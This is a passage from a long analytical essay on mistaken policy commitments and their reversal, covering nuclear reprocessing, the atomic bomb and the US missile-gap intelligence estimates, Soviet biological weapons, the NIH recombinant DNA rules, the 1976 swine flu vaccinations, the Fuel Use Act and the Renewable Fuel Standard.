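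The programmes that ended all needed fresh consent from somebody outside them. Clinch River needed a yearly vote, Kalkar a licence from a hostile state government, THORP new contracts, and Superphénix the support of a coalition that included the Greens. Rokkasho receives its money under a standing law, so its opponents have no regular occasion to stop it. Requiring fresh outside consent is a plausible lesson for anyone designing a programme, but it comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known.

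The six countries' decisions also affected one another. Germany could close its own plant because it sent fuel to France and Britain, and German and Japanese money helped build THORP. Germany's exit therefore prolonged reprocessing in France and Britain. Dry storage may also be a result of abandoning reprocessing rather than a cause, because a country that stops reprocessing needs another way to store its fuel.

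South Korea is a closer comparison with Japan. It also imports most of its energy, and it faces filling spent fuel pools and local resistance. It has argued that it needs reprocessing for these reasons. But the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess in the 1980s and withheld it from South Korea in its 2015 agreement with Seoul. South Korea has no commercial reprocessing plant, and its reactors have kept running, with dry storage at the Wolsong site. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support a process leading towards South Korean reprocessing, so South Korea may yet build a plant. If it does, it will have the records of THORP and Rokkasho to consult and could not blame the decision on a 1970s forecast.

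## Arms races against rivals who were not racing

Finding out whether an enemy is building a new weapon is harder than finding out how much uranium there is, because the enemy can hide the answer, lie about it, or change its plans in response. Between 1939 and 1961, American experts twice urged their government to rush to build a weapon because they believed that a hostile dictatorship was rushing too. The first was the atomic bomb, and the second was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. Both times the rival had decided against the crash programme that the experts feared. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, has drawn a general warning from these cases, and the documents support some parts of it better than others.

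### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Several of the physicists who saw what it could lead to had fled Hitler, including Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

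The German government considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Americans were still racing Germany when Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction that December, six months after the German decision.

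The Allies did not learn that Germany was not close to having a bomb until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard much the same from a British colleague and resigned. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed in July, and in August the United States dropped the bomb on two cities in Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Seventy scientists had signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but officials did not pass it on to him.

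The project therefore continued after its original reason was gone. This was partly inertia, but most of the money had also been spent, and within months there was a new use for the bomb in the war with Japan. The scientists had agreed to build a deterrent against Germany, but by the time they finished, other people had decided how to use it.

### From bombers to missiles

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range bombers. The Soviets had about 30 of their main new type in 1956 and built only 93 in total. Meanwhile, the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500. In his last message to Congress, President Eisenhower called the bomber gap "always a fiction" and said the missile gap appeared to be another, as quoted in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

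The belief in a missile gap took hold in the autumn of 1957. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. A panel of advisers under H. Rowan Gaither was then finishing a study for the National Security Council, which had ordered it in April mainly to consider whether to build shelters for civilians. More than ninety people contributed, according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published collection of official papers. The panel's report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), reached the Council on 7 November. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might leave the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, "almost completely vulnerable".

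American bombers were vulnerable because they stood on a limited number of known airfields and the United States had no reliable way to detect approaching missiles. With enough ICBMs, the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of the bombers on the ground and faced little retaliation. The argument therefore depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have and when.

### What the agencies estimated

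The CIA, the State Department, the armed services and other agencies prepared the official answers together in National Intelligence Estimates. An agency that disagreed could record its own figure. The table shows how many ICBM launchers the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate, 1961 | Army and Navy, 1961 | Air Force, 1961 | Main estimate, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
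| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | | | 91 |

The later count comes from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history. The first row comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) in Foreign Relations of the United States, and the second row's 1961 figures come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

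In February 1960, US intelligence agencies disagreed over whether the Soviet Union would have 140 or 200 launchers by the middle of 1961, though they all thought more than 200 was unlikely. Their estimates were at most 60 apart, but even the lowest was 136 above the actual number, 4. The agencies' agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy because they shared their largest error.

American analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would widely deploy its first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, because it kept testing the missile. But the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and used a fuel that crews could not store in it for long, and each site needed a railway line and a great deal of equipment. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and develop a better missile. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had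 organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA papers that year accepted this as fact.

Contrary evidence arrived early. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August 1959, it had seen 15 and concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. In April 1960 a working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found any sign of them.

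The agencies disagreed about what the failure to find launch sites meant. The Army's intelligence chief argued that it was itself evidence, and that by setting it aside his colleagues were drifting into "unrealistic over-estimation", as he wrote in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* in Foreign Relations of the United States. His Air Force counterpart thought it proved only how well the Soviet Union hid things. In June 1961 he listed six areas with "reasonably good evidence" of missiles and about twenty more suspected areas. He added that if some of these proved mistaken, others would undoubtedly replace them, which meant that no search could have refuted his belief.

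Each service's estimate also suited its budget. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-sponsored study of the affair, point out that the largest exaggerations came from the service most likely to gain from a large threat, the Air Force, which flew the bombers and wanted the missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their lower figures, although closer to the truth, also served their interests. A president therefore could not have identified the better analysts by looking for disinterested ones.

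Politicians outside the administration had fewer doubts about the missile gap. The defence secretary had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When his successor reported in January 1960 that there was no gap, he explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators suspected a trick. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, told the Senate that the country was "gambling with our survival".

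### What the satellites found

American U-2 spy planes could have shown whether there was a missile gap, but each flight covered only a strip of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months for fear of provoking Moscow. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile bases, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Bird and Bird show that U-2 pictures did not prove before the 1960 election that there was no gap, although the National Park Service says they did in its account of the Minuteman missile. To rule out a gap, analysts needed pictures of every area where missiles might be.

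The first successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Coverage improved over the next year. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was a bluff and practically did not exist. Photographs taken that June and July showed two missile complexes, and many other suspected areas turned out to be empty. On 6 September the CIA's acting director sent the White House a revised view (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*). He now thought that an estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high", and that Soviet leaders had chosen to build a smaller force than they could have.

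The agencies formalized the change on 21 September in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) in Foreign Relations of the United States. They put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the following months. The Air Force still dissented, but it had lowered its own mid-1961 figure from at least 120 to about 50.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, writes in his memoir that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with "exactly four ICBMs". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* repeats the figure. But the June estimate usually cited for it, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives 50 to 100, and neither estimate from that year gives a total of four.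 Ellsberg's number matches what analysts worked out later in the 1960s. Officials did not have that figure in 1961, which matters for judging their decisions. They learned that September that the United States was ahead, but the lead they could be sure of was smaller than Ellsberg's ten to one. The United States then had 42 ICBMs, roughly two to four times the estimated Soviet force, and 80 missiles on submarines.

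The Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe, and was working hard on its second type of ICBM. Penkovsky had warned that it would eventually have many ICBMs. The competition did take place, but the Americans were mistaken about its first few years.

### Minuteman after the gap

Minuteman was a solid-fuelled ICBM that the Air Force could keep ready in underground silos for years and launch in about a minute. In their last weeks in office, Eisenhower's officials set a goal of 540 missiles by mid-1964. General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command wanted ten thousand.

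Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 on mobile launchers by mid-1967. It is dated 23 September, two days after the new intelligence estimate. The Air Force had asked for 2,300 in silos and 300 on mobile launchers. Kennedy's budget mostly followed McNamara's recommendation. The government soon dropped the mobile version but kept the total of 1,000.

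For mid-1964, the date of Eisenhower's goal, McNamara planned a force of 600, only 60 more than Eisenhower had. The rest of the increase came in the next three years, which Eisenhower's goal did not cover. Writers often present the whole increase as a near doubling of Eisenhower's force after the reason for it had vanished, but that compares figures for two different dates. McNamara also cut the Air Force's request by more than half. He calculated that the services' full proposals would cost about $10 billion extra over five years and destroy very few additional targets.

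He had new reasons as well as the old ones. He wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack, strike the remaining Soviet bombers and missile sites, and still hold some back to threaten cities. The number the United States needed therefore depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. Soviet ICBM sites made up between a third and well over half of his target list for 1967. But his figures for the Soviet force were out of date. He told Kennedy that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, when the agencies had just settled on 10 to 25, and his forecast of 200 to 400 for mid-1964 dated from June. This was probably because he had already sent the services a draft on 29 August.

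The same memorandum gives a good reason to build fewer missiles. McNamara was expanding the factories to produce more than 60 missiles a month, and he wrote that if the Soviet Union built faster than expected, "we are confident that we will find out about it in time". The government could therefore have ordered a smaller force and waited, since satellites had just made waiting much safer. Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, and the Bureau of the Budget pressed for cuts that autumn. They failed, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VIII* in Foreign Relations of the United States. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force had complained on 18 September, in LeMay (1961), *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS*, that reductions below what the services wanted were not justified, and Congress tended to agree with him. A thousand missiles was roughly the number a defence secretary could defend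 against pressure from both sides, and one Pentagon adviser later called it a round number.

In 1962 McNamara began to move away from the doctrine of striking Soviet forces, which he had used to justify the figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. He noted that relative strength after a nuclear war meant little once each side could destroy the other. Yet *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, his plan for 1968 to 1972, still recommended 1,000 of the missiles and proposed fitting some of them with several warheads each.

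The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos across five states of the northern plains. They are a later model that entered service in 1970. In July 2024 the Defense Department estimated that their replacement, called Sentinel, would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated four years earlier. It judged the programme too important to cancel. The Air Force has since concluded that it will have to dig mostly new silos.

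Blaming that bill on the missile gap would be a stretch. Supporters of silos now argue that an attacker would have to aim hundreds of warheads at them, and that Russia and China have silos of their own. Opponents reply that missiles in known positions pressure a president to launch within minutes of a warning that might be false. Neither argument depends on what anyone believed in 1960. But the older decision still has an influence, because it left the country with bases, launch crews, and senators from the states that house them, and planners start each replacement by assuming the silos will hold missiles.

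### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Americans destroyed their stocks. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. But Soviet officials believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would violate the convention, and partly for that reason they violated it too. Their secret programme became the largest in history and was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed.

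The influence of that belief is less certain here than in the American cases. Outsiders have no records comparable to the estimates, footnotes and memoranda that the United States has released, and officials who simply wanted the weapons would also have said that the other side was cheating. By the mid-1970s the programme's laboratories, factories and military clients stood to benefit from continued suspicion of the Americans. Nixon's decision was unilateral and came with no inspections, so a suspicious government had few ways to verify it.

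### Belfield's argument

Belfield wrote about these cases in 2022 as a caution to people who worry about artificial intelligence. He argues that in both the 1940s and the 1950s, able and well-meaning experts became convinced that they were in a race for survival against a totalitarian state, so they called for a sprint and joined it. Because the rival was not sprinting, the main effect was to bring a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. He suggests that the atomic bomb came perhaps a decade early and the ICBM build-up about five years early. A sprint can also create a race, since the Soviet Union built its bomb by 1949 with help from secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project.

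He concludes that experts should make sure the race exists, distrust demands for secrecy, and remember that governments cannot run such a race without them.

His counterfactual is more convincing for the bomb than for the missile. Congress seems very unlikely to have spent 0.4% of GDP on an unproven weapon in peacetime. But Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so belief in a missile gap cannot have started that programme. The false belief could more plausibly explain why, after Sputnik, the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, including Minuteman.

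The Army and Navy dissents appeared in the intelligence estimates themselves, where every cleared reader could see them, and the August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. The columnist Joseph Alsop published the gist of the September 1961 estimate four days after the agencies approved it, and in October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech to let Moscow know that Washington knew the truth about Soviet forces. The shorter statement of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists therefore somewhat overstates the secrecy when it presents the dissents as sidelined and the truth as secret for years. Secrecy did more harm before 1961, when voters heard the alarming claims in public and could not see how thin the evidence was.

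### The hindsight objection

Critics reply that Belfield judges people by what they could not have known. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified the Manhattan Project.

A simple calculation supports the scientists. Suppose that bringing nuclear weapons forward does 1 unit of harm, that a German monopoly would do 20, and that a sprint would certainly prevent that monopoly. With a 10% chance of a German bomb, the sprint prevents 2 units of harm on average and causes 1. It is worth doing at any probability above 5%. Belfield accepts this conclusion, and the Bulletin article concedes that the scientists were "surely right" in 1942. Einstein called signing the letter a great mistake but added that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification.

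Belfield replies that better information would have been valuable, and that the sprints continued after it arrived. The same numbers support the first point. If a spy could settle the question before the sprint began, the United States would sprint only in the one case in ten where Germany was building a bomb. The average gain would rise from 1 unit to 1.9, so the spy's report would be worth 0.9 units, nearly as much as the sprint would cost. Even when sprinting is the right decision, it can be worth spending heavily to find out whether the sprint is necessary.

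That assumes the answer comes in time, and it may not. The United States needed four years, a new kind of satellite and a Soviet traitor to establish that the missile gap did not exist, and the U-2 flight meant to help settle the question set off a diplomatic crisis. The advice to confirm that a race exists is sound for a government that can do so within a year or two, but less useful to one that would have to wait four years with its bombers unprotected.

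The other half of the reply depends on the case. By the end of 1944 a German bomb was no longer a reason to continue. Many of those who went on had the war with Japan in mind, and whether that was a good enough reason is a separate moral question from the mistake about Germany. The missile decisions of late 1961 are harder to excuse as insurance. A speaker at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recalled that Kennedy wanted the country to "err on the side of security", but there were safer ways to do that. The Gaither panel had recommended an early-warning system and bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, measures that protected the bombers without threatening anything on the Soviet side. McNamara was also confident that he could see a Soviet build-up coming.

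### Errors in the other direction

American experts have also underestimated a rival's progress. One estimate after the war gave the Soviet Union about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, after four. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, records US intelligence agencies' judgment in March 1963 that Soviet leaders were not trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. In December 1966, the Department of Defense reported in *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966) that the Soviet Union had put ICBMs into hardened silos faster than forecast the year before. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of ICBMs around 1970. The American build-up and the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis may both have encouraged the Soviet build-up, but the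 released estimates don't show how much each contributed.

By 1976 the fear of Soviet superiority had returned, and this time the Soviet Union did have more missiles than the United States. The Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the Gaither Report so that members of Congress could see an earlier version of that fear.

Belfield mentions some of these opposite cases, and accepts that nobody has counted whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. He thinks overestimates are more likely, because fear and military budgets push that way. The missile gap fits that explanation well. But underestimates can also lead to rushed commitments. The surprise of the 1949 Soviet atomic test helped persuade President Truman, five months later, to go ahead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and tested their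 first thermonuclear device in 1953, less than a year after the Americans.

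## Mistaken policies that were revised

The breeder programmes, Rokkasho and the thousand Minuteman missiles are well documented partly because they lasted so long. Long-lived mistakes are also overrepresented in any survey of policies now in force. Suppose that governments adopt ten mistaken policies a year, drop nine after a year and keep the tenth for fifty. After fifty years, there will be 9 short-lived mistakes and 50 long-lived ones in force at any time. An observer would conclude that 85% of mistakes last for decades, although governments correct 90% of them after a year.

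Studying only the mistaken commitments that got stuck also distorts explanations of why they got stuck. Suppose that 20 of 100 mistaken commitments got stuck, and that 18 of those 20 involved expensive facilities. If only 20 of the 80 reversed commitments involved such facilities, then 47% of the commitments with them got stuck (18 of 38), compared with 3% of those without (2 of 62). But if 72 of the 80 reversed commitments involved them, the rate was 20% either way. Someone who studied only the 20 stuck cases could not tell whether the facilities made a difference.

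The United States offers four cases for comparison, three of which the government reversed.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Much of this work used the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer. In 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that the work should resume under containment rules matched to the supposed risk of each experiment.

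The consensus at the Asilomar conference was that the hazards of recombinant DNA research were plausible enough to need rules. Paul Berg, who chaired the organising committee, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that some notable participants disagreed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued rules on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, later joked that the drafting committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

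The rules began to look too strict almost at once. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, they clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough outside experts on infection, who did not share the panel's errors and knew that the laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

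Even so, NIH did not finish revising the rules until the end of 1978. It had announced that it would revise them often but had not set a procedure for doing so. Fredrickson explains that he wanted to avoid the rigid methods of regulatory agencies, but that the omission had the opposite effect. Opponents of the research attacked the way NIH was making changes, two groups sued, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

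Under the revised guidelines, NIH would publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee would discuss it in public, and the director would decide. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that NIH relaxed the rules in January 1980 and again that November. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. It took five years to free most of the research from rules that had seemed too strict after six months, but most of the relaxation came in the two and a half years after NIH adopted this procedure.

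Congress could have made relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA research much slower. Members introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Two got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Had one passed, each relaxation might have needed another act of Congress. Paul Berg thought it also helped that scientists settled the issue before a permanent opposition formed.

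The researchers restricted by NIH's recombinant DNA rules had the evidence against the rules and sat on the committee that reviewed them. The households that pay for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant through their electricity bills have neither advantage. But such a committee might also have relaxed the rules if the danger had been real. NIH partly guarded against that by adding 14 members in December 1978, six of them non-biologists. In 1981 two prominent scientists proposed making the rules voluntary, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

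Berg reports that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The local biosafety committees set up under the NIH guidelines still exist. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, lightens the rules for low-risk work and keeps the committees.

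### The swine flu vaccinations

In February 1976, government laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, and tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits. On 10 March, the government's immunisation advisers recommended vaccinating the population. Three days later, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a memorandum calling for a decision within two weeks. President Ford announced the programme later that month, and Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate everyone by December.

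Vaccine had to be ordered in March, but the decision to inject it could have waited. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the year's normal supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did then, they could not start again for several months. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, which the next health secretary commissioned, Neustadt and Fineberg count the "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main faults. Sencer gained a tactical advantage by tying the two decisions together, but he left everyone from his own office to the president only two weeks to examine mass vaccination.

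Their other main criticism is that nobody stated what evidence would change the plan. One of the advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked Sencer roughly that question and got no answer. Health officials told Ford that a pandemic was a strong possibility but refused to put a number on it. In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that as long as his officials called the probability "unknown", Ford had no reason to reconsider in July.

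With a numerical probability, he would have known when to reconsider. Suppose the advisers had estimated a 20% chance in March that a pandemic was coming, and had agreed that, if it was, there was a 70% chance of another outbreak by the end of July. When no outbreak came, their estimate should have fallen to 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%. Some of the scientists did estimate probabilities that year, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper.

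Neustadt and Fineberg would have had the government make the vaccine, store it, and start injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Sencer and his programme chief, Millar, replied in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that officials had feared the disease would spread faster than anyone could mobilise to vaccinate against it. Sceptics in the states had claimed they could plan and vaccinate within two months, but the programme's record makes that look optimistic. In one of its best weeks, in November, it reached 6.4 million people, and at that pace the 146 million doses on order would have taken 23 weeks. An actual epidemic would have brought more volunteers and longer queues, but perhaps not enough to nearly triple the pace, as a two-month schedule would have required.

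The stakes also make Sencer's decision look more reasonable than the programme's reputation suggests. Neustadt and Fineberg estimate that the vaccine's one serious side effect killed about one in two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 of the 40 million. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts American deaths from the 1918 pandemic at 546,000. If there was a 1% chance of a repeat, and the vaccine would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, it would have saved 546 lives on average. But in March nobody knew how large the side effect would be, and the calculation leaves out how a false alarm weakens a health agency's next warning.

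The government reversed the policy on 16 December, about nine months after Ford's announcement. The direct cause was a reported side effect, not the absence of a pandemic. The chapter *Starting and Stopping* describes how a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. More reports followed, and a quick survey of neurologists suggested that vaccinated people were at higher risk. Sencer telephoned the assistant secretary for health, who was at the White House, and the officials there went to Ford, who agreed to stop the programme. Sencer and Millar write that the vaccine's benefit would have dwarfed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. The false belief in a coming pandemic had therefore left the programme vulnerable to evidence of side effects.

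The swine flu programme was physically easy to stop because clinics gave the injections one at a time. According to Sencer and Millar, Ford's personal backing made stopping harder. The law that protected the manufacturers also left the government facing claims for years. *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, by the GAO, which audits spending for Congress, records that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totalling about $3.2 billion, and that the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600. Courts were still hearing cases in 1983. The new administration dismissed Sencer, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected CDC's next warnings to meet more doubt. In 1977 the GAO recommended that when a decision must rest on thin evidence, the department should set points in advance at which to formally reconsider it.

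### The Fuel Use Act

Gas companies cut off supplies to some customers in the mid-1970s, and officials concluded that natural gas was running out. In November 1978 Congress passed the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act. It barred utilities from building power plants that used gas or oil as their main fuel, restricted both fuels in large industrial boilers, and required existing power plants to stop burning gas by 1990.

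Federal price controls caused much of the natural gas shortage. They held down the price of gas sold across state lines, so producers explored less and preferred to sell within their own states, where prices were not controlled. The package of energy laws that included the Act also began to lift those controls. Higher prices increased supply and reduced demand, and by the early 1980s the country had a surplus that lasted for most of the decade. Like the forecasters who expected uranium to run out, Congress had mistaken a temporary relation between price and supply for a geological limit.

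Congress corrected the law in two steps. In 1981 it dropped the 1990 deadline for existing plants. In May 1987, eight and a half years after the Act and about five after the surplus appeared, it repealed the ban on new plants. *Public Law 100-42* (1987) replaced the ban with a certificate in which the owner of a new plant states that it could be converted to coal. The energy secretary has 15 days to publish a notice of the certificate and 60 days to request supporting documents. The certificate looks like a small concession to coal companies, which had gained from the ban. They failed to keep the ban itself because gas producers, pipeline companies and industrial users also had lobbies.

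The repeal did not change the plants that utilities had built in the meantime. Most of the large plants that opened in the 1980s to run around the clock burned coal or used nuclear fuel. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant of that period emitted about 0.55 tonnes. A 500-megawatt coal plant running 60% of the time produces 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so it emits about 1.2 million tonnes more each year than a gas plant with the same output, or nearly 50 million tonnes more over forty years.

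The Act was not responsible for all of those plants. A large coal plant could take most of a decade to plan and build, so utilities had already chosen many of the ones that opened in the early 1980s by the time Congress voted. High oil and gas prices were pushing utilities towards coal anyway, and the Department of Energy could grant exemptions from the Act. The Act probably accounts for a modest share of the plants, and nobody can attribute a particular plant to it.

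The legal ban on gas in new power plants lasted less than nine years, while a coal plant can run for fifty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) reports that gas supplied 38% of American electricity in 2021, so the repeal did let power companies choose gas later. But coal plants made up nearly 60% of the 11 gigawatts that owners had planned to retire in 2026, and Reuters reported in *US power plants may avert retirement in 2026, EIA says* (2026) that many of those retirements might be delayed because demand and prices were high.

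### The Renewable Fuel Standard

The fourth policy, the Renewable Fuel Standard, is still growing. It requires refiners and fuel importers to blend minimum volumes of biofuel into what they sell. Congress created it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in December 2007, setting a path to 36 billion gallons by 2022, of which corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion. Members of Congress wanted to reduce oil imports and support farmers, and also believed ethanol would reduce carbon emissions. Corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, and the usual estimate was that ethanol's emissions were about 20% lower than gasoline's, including those from fertiliser, farm machinery and distilling.

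Two months later, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues (2008) challenged that estimate in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change*. They reasoned that if American corn is used for fuel, food prices rise and farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to replace the lost crops, which releases the carbon stored there. They modeled the effect of a large increase in ethanol production on world agriculture and spread the released carbon over thirty years.

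| | Grams of CO₂-equivalent per megajoule |
|---|---|
| Gasoline | 92 |
| Corn ethanol, ignoring land use | 74 |
| Corn ethanol with Searchinger's land-use estimate (104) | 178 |
| Corn ethanol with a lower land-use estimate (27) | 101 |

Clearing the land releases 104 × 30, or about 3,100 grams, for every megajoule of yearly ethanol output. Ethanol then saves about 18 grams a year per megajoule, so offsetting the release takes around 170 years. In 2010, Thomas Hertel and colleagues produced the lower estimate of 27 grams, allowing more for rising yields and for the animal feed that distilleries make as a by-product. Their estimate is about a quarter of Searchinger's but still exceeds the 18-gram saving.

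Later work has not settled whether corn ethanol is better for the climate than gasoline. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark et al., 2022) looked back at what farmers had done and estimated that the mandate raised corn prices by about 30% and added 2.1 million hectares of American cropland between 2008 and 2016. It also estimated that corn ethanol's emissions were no lower than gasoline's and probably at least 24% higher. Critics, including researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, replied that the study overstated the carbon lost from converted land and counted some emissions twice. Lark's team defended its figures. Argonne's 2021 analysis had put ethanol's emissions more than 40% below gasoline's, because distilleries and farms had become more efficient and the laboratory's estimate of emissions from land-use change was low.

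The main disagreement is over how much new cropland a gallon of ethanol causes. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what farmers would have planted without the mandate. Some of the disputants work for or with the industry, but that does not make their calculations wrong. The evidence available in 2007 did not justify claiming a clear 20% saving, and whether there is any saving remains unresolved.

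Congress had provided a way to reconsider the policy. The law required fuel from new corn-ethanol plants to emit at least 20% less than gasoline, and it required EPA to include significant emissions from land-use change. This was an unusually good example of stating in advance what evidence would count. In 2010 EPA calculated a saving of 21% for an efficient new plant, which narrowly passed. But the law exempted plants that were already operating or under construction in December 2007, and these could supply most of the 15 billion gallons, so the test applied mainly to plants that had not yet been built.

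The law also lets EPA waive the required volumes if they would severely harm the economy or the environment, or if there is too little fuel. EPA refused waivers to Texas in 2008 and to several states during the 2012 drought, but it has granted them far more readily when fuel was short. Congress had called for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel, made from stalks, grasses and other plant waste, in 2022, but companies never learned to make it at that scale. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) again partly waived the 2025 cellulosic requirement, and the 2026 requirement is 1.36 billion gallons.

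For years after 2022, the Renewable Fuel Standard statute leaves the required volumes of renewable fuel to EPA, which must weigh climate effects among other factors, so EPA can lower them without a new law. On 27 March 2026, EPA raised them to the highest in the programme's history. Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* gives the totals as 26.81 billion gallons of ethanol equivalent for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027. The volume for corn ethanol stays at 15 billion gallons. EPA expects the use of biodiesel and renewable diesel to grow by more than 60% from 2025 levels, and promotes the rule by citing $10 billion for rural economies and 100,000 jobs.

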